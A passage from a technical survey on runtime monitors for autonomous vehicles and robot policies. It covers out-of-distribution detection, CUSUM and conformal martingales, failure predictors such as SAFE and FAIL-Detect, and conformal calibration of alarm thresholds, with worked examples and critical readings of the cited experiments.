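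Remote objects cause a different problem for object detectors, because a monitor can score an object only after the detector draws a box around it. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that detectors often mistook near objects for known classes and mostly ignored remote ones. The monitors identified about 14% of the near unknown objects. They did worst with detectors trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, when the unknown objects came from general photographs. In that case, monitors using output scores found about 3% of the objects, and those using internal features found about 9%. Earlier tests had hidden how many objects detectors ignored, because in one of them a driving detector drew no box in 59% of the images, and those images were left out of the AUROC.

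*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) treated Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes, as normal and tried to flag images of Indian roads. The nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 99.8%. Of two models that estimate their own uncertainty, Prior2Former reached 70.2% and U3HS only 9.5%, which means that U3HS usually rated the Indian images as more normal than the Cityscapes ones. Even the 99.8% may partly reflect differences in camera and processing between the two collections, and Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that a detector can exploit such differences.

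Bad weather changes images of both known and unknown objects. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to both kinds of image at the strongest setting. Scores that rely on training statistics, such as Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, fell to an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance. In a snowstorm, such a score might correctly show that conditions are unusual but fail to distinguish a familiar car from an unknown object.

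### Why one frame is weak evidence

A threshold that passes 95% of normal images raises a false alarm on one image in twenty, or once a second for a camera recording 20 frames a second. The flooded-road requirement in the previous section allowed one false alarm per 20,000 kilometres. At 20 metres per second and ten images a second, covering that distance takes 278 hours and produces ten million images. The ImageNet test in OpenOOD has 45,000 normal images, far too few to measure such a low rate.

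Several frames together are much stronger evidence than one. In the example with averages of 0 and 1, a frame that scores 1 is only 1.6 times as likely under the changed conditions as under normal ones, but ten such frames are 148 times as likely if they are independent.

Successive camera frames usually aren't independent. Frames a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and a road sign that an autoencoder reconstructs badly stays in view for many of them. If each frame has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of ten false alarms in a row is about one in ten trillion when the frames are independent, but 5% when they are practically copies. In their simulated braking runs, Cai and Koutsoukos found that the correlation between scores dropped below 0.1 only for frames more than nine apart. A monitor could use every tenth frame, but at 20 frames a second this leaves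 only two readings per second.

### Adding up scores with CUSUM

The cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed an allowance:

S₀ = 0, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − δ), with an alarm when Sₜ > τ

sₜ is the score of frame t, δ is the allowance and τ is the threshold. Engineers set δ between the average score in normal conditions and the average they want to detect. The total then drains back to zero in normal driving and climbs after a change. The monitor stores a single number and does one addition and one comparison per frame.

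Suppose δ is 2. A sign raises the score in frames 4 and 5, and fog begins in frame 10. The monitor resets the total to zero after each alarm (marked with an asterisk).

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with τ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4* | | |
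| Total with τ = 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7* |

With a threshold of 3, the monitor reacts at the third foggy frame but also raises a false alarm at the sign. With a threshold of 6, it raises no alarm at the sign but doesn't react until the fifth foggy frame. At ten frames a second and 20 metres per second, the vehicle travels 4 metres further in those two extra frames.

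Over a long drive, the trade-off between false alarms and delay is better than this short example suggests. If scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their average rises from 0 to 1, and δ is 0.5, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per 340 frames and an average delay of about 8 frames at a threshold of 4. Raising the threshold to 8 doubles the delay to about 16 frames but makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer, at one per 19,000 frames. Reaching one in ten million frames requires a threshold of about 14.3, which gives a delay of 29 frames, or 2.9 seconds at ten frames a second. If the car must also have the 3.5 seconds of warning specified in the flood requirement, evidence of the water must be visible 6.4 seconds ahead, which is 128 metres at 20 metres per second. Correlated frames make all these figures worse.

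### Betting against normal conditions

CUSUM needs scores with a known typical size. Conformal martingales need only their ranks. Engineers set aside n calibration images that the monitor did not train on and record their scores α₁ to αₙ. The p-value of a new frame with score α is the share of calibration images that are at least as unusual:

p = (number of i with αᵢ ≥ α) / n

If 20 of 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new frame, the frame's p-value is 0.01. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) explain in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that the method requires exchangeable data, meaning data that are equally probable in any order. If the calibration images and new frames meet this condition, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. After the input distribution changes, small p-values become more common.

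A martingale treats each frame's p-value as the outcome of a bet. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each frame by ε p^(ε − 1), where p is the frame's p-value and ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. The factor averages exactly 1 over evenly spread p-values, so the capital is not expected to grow while conditions are normal.

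If nothing has changed, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the drive lasts. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as it has 100. Its average capital across drives can't exceed the 1 it started with, but if it reached 100 in more than 1% of drives, those drives alone would push the average above 1. Real changes can show up quickly, since three frames with p = 0.01 turn 1 into 125.

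A frame more unusual than every calibration image gets p = 0, which makes the capital infinite. The usual correction adds the new frame to the n calibration images, so that p is at least 1/(n + 1). Correlated frames are a more serious problem because the 1% bound no longer holds. A single odd sign that produces p = 0.01 in three nearly identical frames also takes the capital to 125.

The capital also shrinks in normal driving, by about 18% per frame in a typical run with ε = 0.5. After a minute of this at 20 frames a second, the monitor would need about 147 frames with p = 0.01, or more than seven seconds, to reach 100. The simple mixture martingale averages over all values of ε, so there is no need to pick one. Detectors for vehicles also restart the bet or use only recent frames. Either step shortens the delay but gives up the guarantee for the whole drive.

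### Comparing two sets of images

Sometimes no single frame is unusual but the mix has changed. A two-sample test compares a reference set of feature lists x with a recent set y. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a similarity function k, often k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The width σ sets how quickly the similarity falls:

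MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

x′ and y′ are further members of the same sets as x and y. Suppose half the reference images show city streets and half show motorways. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 between images of the same type and 0 otherwise. If the recent images have the same mix, all three averages are 0.5 and the result is 0. If the recent images show only motorways, the averages are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the result is 0.5, though every image is of a familiar type.

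With 100 images in each set, the test requires 19,900 similarity calculations, and the number grows with the square of the set size. Engineers can set a threshold by shuffling the two sets together many times and seeing how large the result gets by chance. Shuffling again assumes that the images are exchangeable, so a hundred frames from one drive can look like a change even when nothing is wrong. A change in the mix may also be harmless, as when a car spends the day on motorways.

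*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a detector trained on daytime images from BDD100K did much worse at night. It used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare generated images with real ones, and proposed using such a measure as an early sign that a model needs retraining. MMD is better suited to this than to emergency alarms, because it needs a large sample, which takes time to collect.

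### A detector for emergency braking

Cai and Koutsoukos combined several of these methods and tested them in the CARLA driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and a learned controller brakes so that the car stops 1 to 3 metres short. The network's average error was 0.56 metres on test images with little or no rain (a simulator setting of 0 to 20). In a run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 9 metres and the car crashed.

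Both monitors were trained on the same 8,160 images as the distance network and calibrated on 2,040 more. One monitor uses a variational autoencoder to produce N slightly different reconstructions of each frame. It converts each reconstruction error into a p-value, combines the p-values in a mixture martingale, and adds up the martingale's logarithm over time with CUSUM. The other monitor uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), a network trained to map all normal images close to a fixed point c. Its score is ‖φ(x) − c‖², where φ(x) is the network's output. Since it produces only one score per frame, it combines the p-values of the last N frames.

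Some versions also use a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each part of the image influences the predicted distance. An odd detail in the sky then counts for less than one on the car ahead.

The test had 200 runs. In 108 the rain stayed within the training range, and in 92 it rose past 20 during the run. The delay counts from that moment, and the camera records 20 frames a second. These results are for settings that gave no false alarms:

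| Monitor | N | False alarms | Rainy runs missed | Average delay | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) | 31 ms |
| Autoencoder, saliency map | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 23.4 frames (1.17 s) | 36 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) | 2 ms |
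| SVDD, saliency map | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 14.3 frames (0.72 s) | 4 ms |

SVDD was faster and needed less computation. At 95 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres during a delay of 0.66 seconds. Lowering SVDD's threshold from 14 to 12 with N = 10 cut the delay to 14.4 frames but caused one false alarm. The paper's text gives a delay below 20 frames for all four methods, but its results show 21 to 24 for the autoencoder with a saliency map. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the later alarms make sense, since rain slightly above 20 hardly affects the distance estimate. The autoencoder with N = 20 took 65 milliseconds per frame, so it could not keep up with a camera that delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds.

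The martingales here are only scores and lack the 1% guarantee, because the N reconstructions all come from one frame and, as Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge, the frames in the SVDD window are correlated. The two chose the thresholds by searching for settings with few false alarms and short delays, apparently on the same runs they report. The 108 normal runs cover only about 11 kilometres in total, so zero false alarms is far too little evidence for a rate of one per 20,000 kilometres. Because each run ended at the alarm, the experiment does not show whether a fallback could still have prevented the crash.

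They also tried the monitors on a simulated car that drives directly from camera images, where an attacker had painted black lines on the road to mislead it. The monitors raised an alarm in all 105 attacked runs, though the car crashed in only 69. Another test used real images from Ford test vehicles, with training on one cloudy drive over freeways and bridges and testing on a sunny drive through residential streets. The SVDD monitor with N = 20 flagged all 50 unfamiliar sequences, with no false alarms in 50 familiar ones and a delay of about 1.4 seconds. This test was easy because weather and road type changed together.

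### When conditions change slowly

Some changes are much slower than the rain in the braking runs, which grew heavier within seconds. Dirt can collect on a camera lens for months, for example, and CUSUM may never raise an alarm if the average score stays below the allowance δ. In the worked example, normal frames mostly score 1 and δ is 2. If dirt adds 0.01 to the average every day, the average takes 100 days to reach the allowance, and until then the total keeps falling back to zero. A smaller allowance would detect the drift sooner but also raise more false alarms for passing signs.

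The choice of reference matters even more. Suppose the images lose 1% of their brightness each day. A monitor that compares each day with the day before finds only a 1% difference each time, even though the images have lost 45% of their brightness after 60 days. Engineers can also hide the drift by regularly recalibrating the monitor on recent data, because each new calibration set contains a little more of it.

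Some monitors deliberately update the reference they compare inputs against. Lee and colleagues' detector, DART, keeps two average feature lists, one for known objects and one for unknown objects. It scores each new input by its relative distance to the two averages, assigns it to one of them, and gradually updates both so that they can follow the images as weather changes. On ImageNet images with strong corruptions, this raised the AUROC by at least 9 percentage points over earlier methods. But half the images in each batch of the main tests showed unknown objects, a far larger share than a car would normally meet. DART is also meant to ignore changes that affect known and unknown objects alike, so it could miss a slowly thickening film of dirt.

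A fixed reference from the development data reveals such a drift, but it also reacts to bare trees in winter and new car models. Engineers can run both kinds of check at different speeds. A CUSUM monitor in the car checks for changes within seconds, while a two-sample test at the depot compares each week's images with the original data. If the depot test raises an alarm, staff have time to clean the lens, or to label a sample of recent images and measure whether the detector's error rate has risen.

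## Predicting failure from planned actions and behaviour

Even a perfect novelty detector raises needless alarms, since a system can often handle unusual inputs. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested a small network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. After they changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, the network often kept the pole up even when the cart and pole moved very differently than in training. Other monitors therefore predict whether the system is about to fail, using its planned actions or its behaviour so far.

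### Forecasting a broken safety rule

Lin and colleagues' monitor takes a vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings, predicts the next five with a neural network, and checks whether the predicted path breaks a safety rule. Engineers write the rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until", so a rule can require a car to drive slowly until it is far enough from an obstacle. The collision-avoidance rule requires the vehicle to always stay more than c metres from every obstacle over the next H steps.

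Robustness is the signed margin by which a rule holds. For the collision rule it is

ρ = min d(t, i) − c

where d(t, i) is the distance to obstacle i at step t, and the minimum covers all obstacles and all H steps. "Always" takes the worst moment because a single violation breaks the rule. "Eventually" would take the best moment instead.

Suppose a car must stay at least 0.30 metres from the walls, and its predicted distances from the nearest wall over the next five steps are 0.80, 0.65, 0.52, 0.45 and 0.48 metres. The smallest is 0.45, so the robustness is 0.15 metres and the rule holds. If the fourth distance were 0.25, the robustness would be −0.05 metres, meaning the car would come 5 centimetres too close.

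The forecast can be wrong, so five steps after each forecast the monitor compares it with the true margin and records how much it overestimated that margin. The monitor sets an allowance C that covers about 90% of the recorded errors, and raises an alarm whenever the predicted margin is below C. If C is 0.20 metres, the car's predicted margin of 0.15 metres triggers an alarm.

Past errors predict new ones less well when conditions change, so the monitor also adjusts the share of recorded errors that may exceed C, using adaptive conformal prediction. The share starts at 10%. It falls by 0.45 percentage points whenever a new error exceeds C, which makes C larger, and rises by 0.05 points whenever an error stays within C. The two adjustments balance when one error in ten exceeds C. Over T steps, the average probability that an error stays within C is at least 0.9 − 21/T, however conditions change.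 This bound is 79.5% over 200 steps and about 89% over 2,000. Because it applies only to the average, bad forecasts can still cluster at dangerous moments. In the experiments, the measured rate of errors staying within C dropped suddenly in places that were hard to drive through, such as sharp corners.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles with learned controllers. One was a small model racing car that steered around a square corridor, 1.5 metres wide, using 21 lidar beams. They removed some of the beams or added noise to them. The other was a car on a two-lane race track. It had learned to drive with one other vehicle present and was tested with up to five. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

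| Condition | Forecast alone | With the allowance C | With C and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model car, normal | 40% / 93% | 90% / 56% | – |
| Model car, five beams missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Model car, strongest noise | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Race car, up to five others | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With the allowance, the monitor usually caught many more violations but raised more false alarms, and the allowance hardly helped when five beams were missing. Retraining helped much more in that case. The monitor saved the stretches of driving it had forecast badly, grouped similar ones and trained an extra predictor for each group. While driving, it chose the predictor that suited the current movements. This raised the average warning from 3.1 to 4.75 steps, out of a possible five. However, the monitor had by then collected examples of the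 same fault, so the 56% in the middle column is a better guide to how it would perform when it first encountered a fault.

A fixed allowance worked less well, covering only 64% of the errors instead of the intended 90% with up to five other cars on the track. Lin and colleagues note that retraining can take a lot of computation. They also assume that the monitor is given the exact positions of the walls and other cars, so they do not address objects that perception has missed.

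### Robot policies and the elapsed-time artefact

Failure is hard to define with a formula when a robot folds a towel, because the arm can be in a safe position while the towel ends up in a heap. Researchers therefore fit failure monitors to recorded runs. Some monitors need both failed and successful runs, while others need only successful ones.

The robots in these studies run learned policies that turn camera images into a short plan of movements. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, and the policy then makes a new one. Most of the policies are generative, meaning they draw each plan at random from a learned distribution, so the same images can lead to different plans.

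Recorded runs can make a useless monitor look excellent, because failed runs usually last longer than successful ones. In the LIBERO benchmark, the simulator stops a run when the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it continue to a time limit. If the limit were 500 steps and every success took at most 350, a monitor that only counted steps and raised an alarm at 400 would catch every failure with no false alarms. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on one set of LIBERO tasks, where elapsed time alone flagged every failure, with false alarms on 10% of successes.

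A time limit is a sensible safeguard for a real robot, but it raises an alarm only after most successful runs would have ended. Elapsed time can also produce misleading results in more complicated monitors, because many add up a score over the run, and the total grows with time even if the individual values carry no information.

Evaluations can remove the artefact by cutting every run of a task to the length of the shortest recorded one. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a monitor of that name, did this for its LIBERO tests. When Jadhav and colleagues applied such a cut, elapsed time's AUROC for distinguishing failed runs from successful ones fell to 50%, no better than chance. However, detecting a failure that begins after the cut then does not improve a monitor's score. Evaluations can instead let every run of a task continue for the same time, whether or not the robot succeeds, as *SAFE*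 did with its real robot.

### Learning from recorded failures

SAFE uses a VLA model's internal features, taken from the last layer before the model turns them into movements. In plots of one model's features on LIBERO, failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region. This suggested that a monitor trained on some tasks could recognise failure in others.

A small network converts the features eₜ at each step into a number between 0 and 1. The simpler version of SAFE adds these numbers up:

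sₜ = g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … + g(eₜ)

Training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps. Each run used for training needs only one label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when a failed run went wrong. Training typically takes less than a minute on a data-centre graphics card, and computing the score adds less than a millisecond per step, under 1% of the time pi0 and pi0-FAST take to produce their movements.

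The simulated tests used OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0-FAST on ten LIBERO tasks, and a reproduction of pi0 on eight tasks in another simulator. The real tests used a Franka arm controlled by pi0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a marker in a cup, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. On new runs of tasks it had trained on, the simpler version reached an AUROC of 81% in simulation and 87% on the real arm.

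People watched recordings of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over, which gave a reference point for measuring warning time. SAFE often raised its alarm earlier. With pi0-FAST on LIBERO, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm can hardly have made a visible mistake by then, so the score may reflect a task or starting layout that the model often fails. Such a warning would still be useful to an operator, but it would not show that SAFE can detect a run going wrong. Jadhav and colleagues compare only runs of the same task, so a monitor cannot improve its score by recognising the harder tasks. Other failed runs looked fine to the human observers until time ran out, and SAFE also had difficulty detecting these.

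### Learning from successes only

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which avoids the need to stage failures. It uses only the demonstrations that trained the policy and some successful runs to set the threshold. They tried several scores, and the most consistent was one that they call logpZO. Its observation O combines image features with the state of the robot, such as whether the gripper is open. A network f learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise:

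Z = O + f(O), with score s = ‖Z‖²

Z looks like a draw from a standard normal distribution when the observation is familiar, but tends to lie farther from zero when it is unfamiliar, which gives a higher score.

The threshold changes during a run because some stages of a task normally score higher than others. At each moment, it equals the average score of the successful runs plus a margin. Conformal calibration sets this margin so that at most 5% of successful runs should trigger an alarm.

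Xu and colleagues used four simulated tasks, including placing a square nut on a peg, and two tasks for a real two-armed Franka robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The balanced accuracy of the best failure score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was picked using the results, while an engineer has to choose one beforehand. The real-robot tests also used few runs, with 30 or fewer successes to set each threshold and 20 to 50 runs to test it.

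logpZO took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card. Its alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended. In the examples Xu and colleagues show, the alarms coincided with visible mistakes, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper. An alarm at that point is early enough to stop the robot and try again, but too late to prevent the drop.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which adds a second signal to look for earlier signs of failure. It raises an alarm only if the observations have been unusual for a while and the policy's plans have also been uncertain.

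FIPER scores observations using random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained to copy its output on observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which tends to be larger for observations that the second network was not trained on.

For the plans, FIPER draws a batch from the policy at every step and measures their entropy. Variance would be misleading here. Suppose a robot may pass a bottle on either side, and four of eight sampled plans pass 10 centimetres to the left and four 10 centimetres to the right. The variance is 100, though every plan is fine. If the eight plans instead pass at −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 centimetres, the variance is only 21, but several of them would hit the bottle. Entropy puts the cases in the right order. With the plans sorted into bins 2 centimetres wide, it is

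E = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of plans in bin j. The first case fills two bins equally, so E is 0.7. The second fills eight, so E is 2.1.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER in five simulated and real environments and report that it was more accurate than existing methods and raised alarms earlier. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but FIPER can then miss a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing. Drawing many plans also takes time. *SAFE* found that producing ten plans instead of one made pi0 1.5 times slower and pi0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

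### Checking consistency and progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which runs two detectors in parallel, one for erratic movement and one for lack of progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which also presents Sentinel, argues that dividing failures this way allows a specialised detector for each kind.

The first detector, STAC, uses the overlap between successive plans. If a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and plans again, both plans cover the next eight movements. STAC samples many versions of each plan and measures how much the two sets differ where they overlap, for instance with the maximum mean discrepancy described in the previous section. It adds up these differences over the run. The total grows quickly if a robot keeps switching between different ways of grasping a cup.

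A robot that is stuck may still produce consistent plans. Sentinel's second detector therefore uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task. Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and recognise a failure only after it is visible. They also find that STAC scores tend to be high when a policy is choosing between two good options.

Xu and colleagues tested STAC without the vision-language model. With 256 sampled plans, it took 1.45 seconds per step, about 40 times as long as logpZO, so they left it out of the real-robot tests. In the square-nut task, STAC's alarm came after 352 steps on average, while successful runs took 151. An alarm that late adds little to a simple time limit. With a threshold that varied over the run, the average fell to 119 steps. In a task that involved moving a drink can, the same change made the alarms earlier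 but less accurate.

How well STAC detects failures also depends on how the policy fails. *SAFE* tested it in simulation with ten sampled plans instead of 256. On tasks the monitors had not been trained on, STAC had the highest AUROC of all methods with pi0-FAST (85%) but was no better than chance with pi0 (48%). When pi0-FAST failed on LIBERO, its movements typically became unstable, which is what STAC is designed to detect.

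### New tasks and new conditions

A monitor trained on failures may learn what failure looks like in particular tasks, and one trained on successes may treat any new task as a failure. *SAFE* compared several scores on familiar tasks and on tasks left out of training. The figures are AUROC:

| Monitor | Simulation, familiar | Simulation, new | Real arm, familiar | Real arm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
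| SAFE, simpler version | 81% | 78% | 87% | 64% |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 82% | 77% | 77% | 59% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| logpZO | 80% | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| Random network distillation | 75% | 66% | 62% | 46% |

SAFE performed best on new tasks, but on the real robot arm its advantage over the nearest-neighbour distance was small and all the monitors were weak. The real tasks were more varied, and the features of failed runs no longer fell in a clearly separate region. Thresholds also transferred poorly to new tasks, where false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five combinations of model and test environment.

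The table does not settle which kind of training data is better. The experimenters also gave the last three methods failed runs, and scored each new run by how much closer it was to past failures than to past successes. In FAIL-Detect's experiments, which trained on successes alone, raising a simulated camera by 10 centimetres mid-run did little harm, and the original thresholds still worked. On the real robot, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel before the folding task and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. They also replaced the white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. Most scores then did worse, and in some cases nearly every run caused an alarm, including the successful ones. They suggest that some of the alarms were reasonable because the successful runs were often slow or jerky. Thresholds set on successes under the new conditions worked better, but someone must first collect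 those runs.

Jadhav and colleagues made a more direct comparison, changing the conditions rather than the tasks. They trained the simpler version of SAFE on 200 simulated runs under normal conditions, and compared it with a monitor that measured the Mahalanobis distance to the successful runs. They then changed conditions such as the lighting, the objects, the camera position or the friction of the gripper. The distance monitor did better in three of five sets of tests. Its AUROC was 81%, compared with 73% for SAFE, on tasks in a single kitchen, but 66%, compared with 74%, on ten long tasks. Training on recorded failures therefore did not always produce a better monitor once conditions had changed.

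In a replay of 434 recorded runs of four VLA models on real SO-101 robot arms, a monitor trained on the outcomes of one task had an AUROC of 62% on that task and 54% after a switch to another task or version of the policy. This was a severe test, since each monitor was trained on only ten runs and every switch also replaced the policy whose features the monitor used. But robot operators update their policies, and a monitor that depends on a policy's internal features may need retraining after each update.

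Several newer monitors are designed to handle such changes. According to Jadhav and colleagues, SAFECAST trains on deliberately altered scenes, and VLA-Scope learns to classify the type of change. Their own method refits part of the monitor after every run, using only whether the robot succeeded.

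## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

Robot engineers often have only a few dozen recorded runs for choosing a monitor's alarm threshold, and they must also show that the resulting error rates will hold after deployment.

### Calibrating on successful runs

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from the ranked scores of past runs. For example, an engineer might have 99 successful runs that the monitor did not train on, and accept false alarms on 10% of successful runs.

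1. Compute the monitor's score throughout each run and keep the highest value, because one moment above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm.
2. Sort the 99 values from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 90th smallest value as the threshold.
4. In operation, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds it.

The highest score of a new successful run can fall into any of 100 places among the 99 old values: below all of them, between two neighbours, or above all of them. If the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, every place is equally likely. Ten of the 100 places lie above the 90th value, so the probability of a false alarm is 10%. For n runs and a target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, with

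k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If k is larger than n, no recorded value is high enough to serve as the threshold. A 10% target needs at least 9 runs, a 5% target 19 and a 1% target 99. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and a 5% target, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 values. Jadhav and colleagues had only five calibration runs for their replay of data from real robot arms, too few for any target below about 17%. They set the target at 50% and reported no false-alarm rate for those arms.

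Leaving out the "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. With 30 runs and a 10% target, the formula gives the 28th value and a false-alarm rate of 3/31, or 9.7%. Without the correction, the engineer would use the 27th value and get a rate of 12.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected version and so calls its error rate approximate.

The threshold can also vary during a run, as in FAIL-Detect. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps it constant, because a robot may work more slowly in changed conditions, and so its fiftieth step may fall in a different stage of the task.

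### What the guarantee covers

The 10% is an average over the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* warns that the rate may not hold exactly for any particular set. If the runs are independent, about 19 in 20 sets of 99 give a true false-alarm rate between 5% and 17%. Smaller sets are more likely to give a rate far above the target. With 19 runs and a 5% target, the true rate has about a one in seven chance of being above 10%.

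The guarantee also applies only to successful runs like the recorded ones. It does not limit how often the monitor will raise false alarms in unfamiliar conditions, or how many failures it will miss.

The premise fails in new conditions because the new run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and half the successful runs used to peak above 0.45. If the robot moves to a kitchen where dim light adds 0.15 to every score without harming its work, half its successful runs now cause alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as other causes of such changes. When Jadhav and colleagues tested SAFE's fixed thresholds in simulation under changed conditions, false-alarm rates ranged from 8% to 23% across sets of tasks, against a target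 of 10%.

An engineer who can predict the changes can add altered runs to the calibration set. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this by adding objects to the scene and rewording instructions, then tested on a real arm with new objects, tasks and lighting. They report F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. For the policy pi0, F1 rose from 0.41 with SAFE to 0.45 when they altered only the calibration runs, and to 0.54 when they also altered the training runs. But a monitor that always raises an alarm scored 0.73 here, because most runs failed. With another policy, pi0-FAST, their method scored 0.81 and constant alarms scored 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not claim that the altered runs are exchangeable with those in service, so the conformal guarantee does not carry over.

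### Calibrating on failed runs

For a car that might hit someone, a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, therefore calibrate on unsafe situations. Suppose an engineer records 39 of them and sets the threshold at their second-lowest score. The score of a new unsafe situation can take any of 40 places in the ranking. The monitor misses the situation only if its score takes one of the two lowest places, so the miss rate is 2/40, or 5%.

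Luo and colleagues prove that their algorithm, given M unsafe examples, has a miss rate of at most ε + 1/(M + 1), where ε is a rate the engineer sets. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires more than 19 examples. With fewer, the algorithm can guarantee 5% only by raising an alarm every time. They recommend about 30 examples.

The first test of the method used driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. A model predicted where other road users would go, and the score depended on how close they would come to the car. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the bound and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. The second test used simulated attempts by a robot gripper to pick up objects. The false-alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate.

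They then replaced the gripper's score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the monitor raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. Conformal calibration can thus bound the miss rate even when the score carries no information, and the problem shows up only in the false alarm rate.

Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues note that a 5% miss rate may reassure a driver who will face at most one dangerous situation, but is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. If the misses all happen in one kind of fog, many cars may miss hazards on the same morning. In Luo and colleagues' driving data, the misses did not cluster much.

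Failed runs are hard to collect, so it helps to use each one both to build the warning score and to calibrate it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for a quadcopter with 25 unsafe flights. A random forest, a standard classifier used for comparison, needed separate data for each step, which left only 10 flights for calibration. The lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed with 10 flights is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 26 for 25 flights.

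### Moving the threshold during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the threshold after each outcome. They developed the method for forecasts, such as the volatility of share prices, but it also works for alarms, and Lin and colleagues' monitor uses a version of it to adjust its allowance. The monitor sets its threshold for a working target αₜ, which starts at the real target α. After each successful run, it updates

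αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

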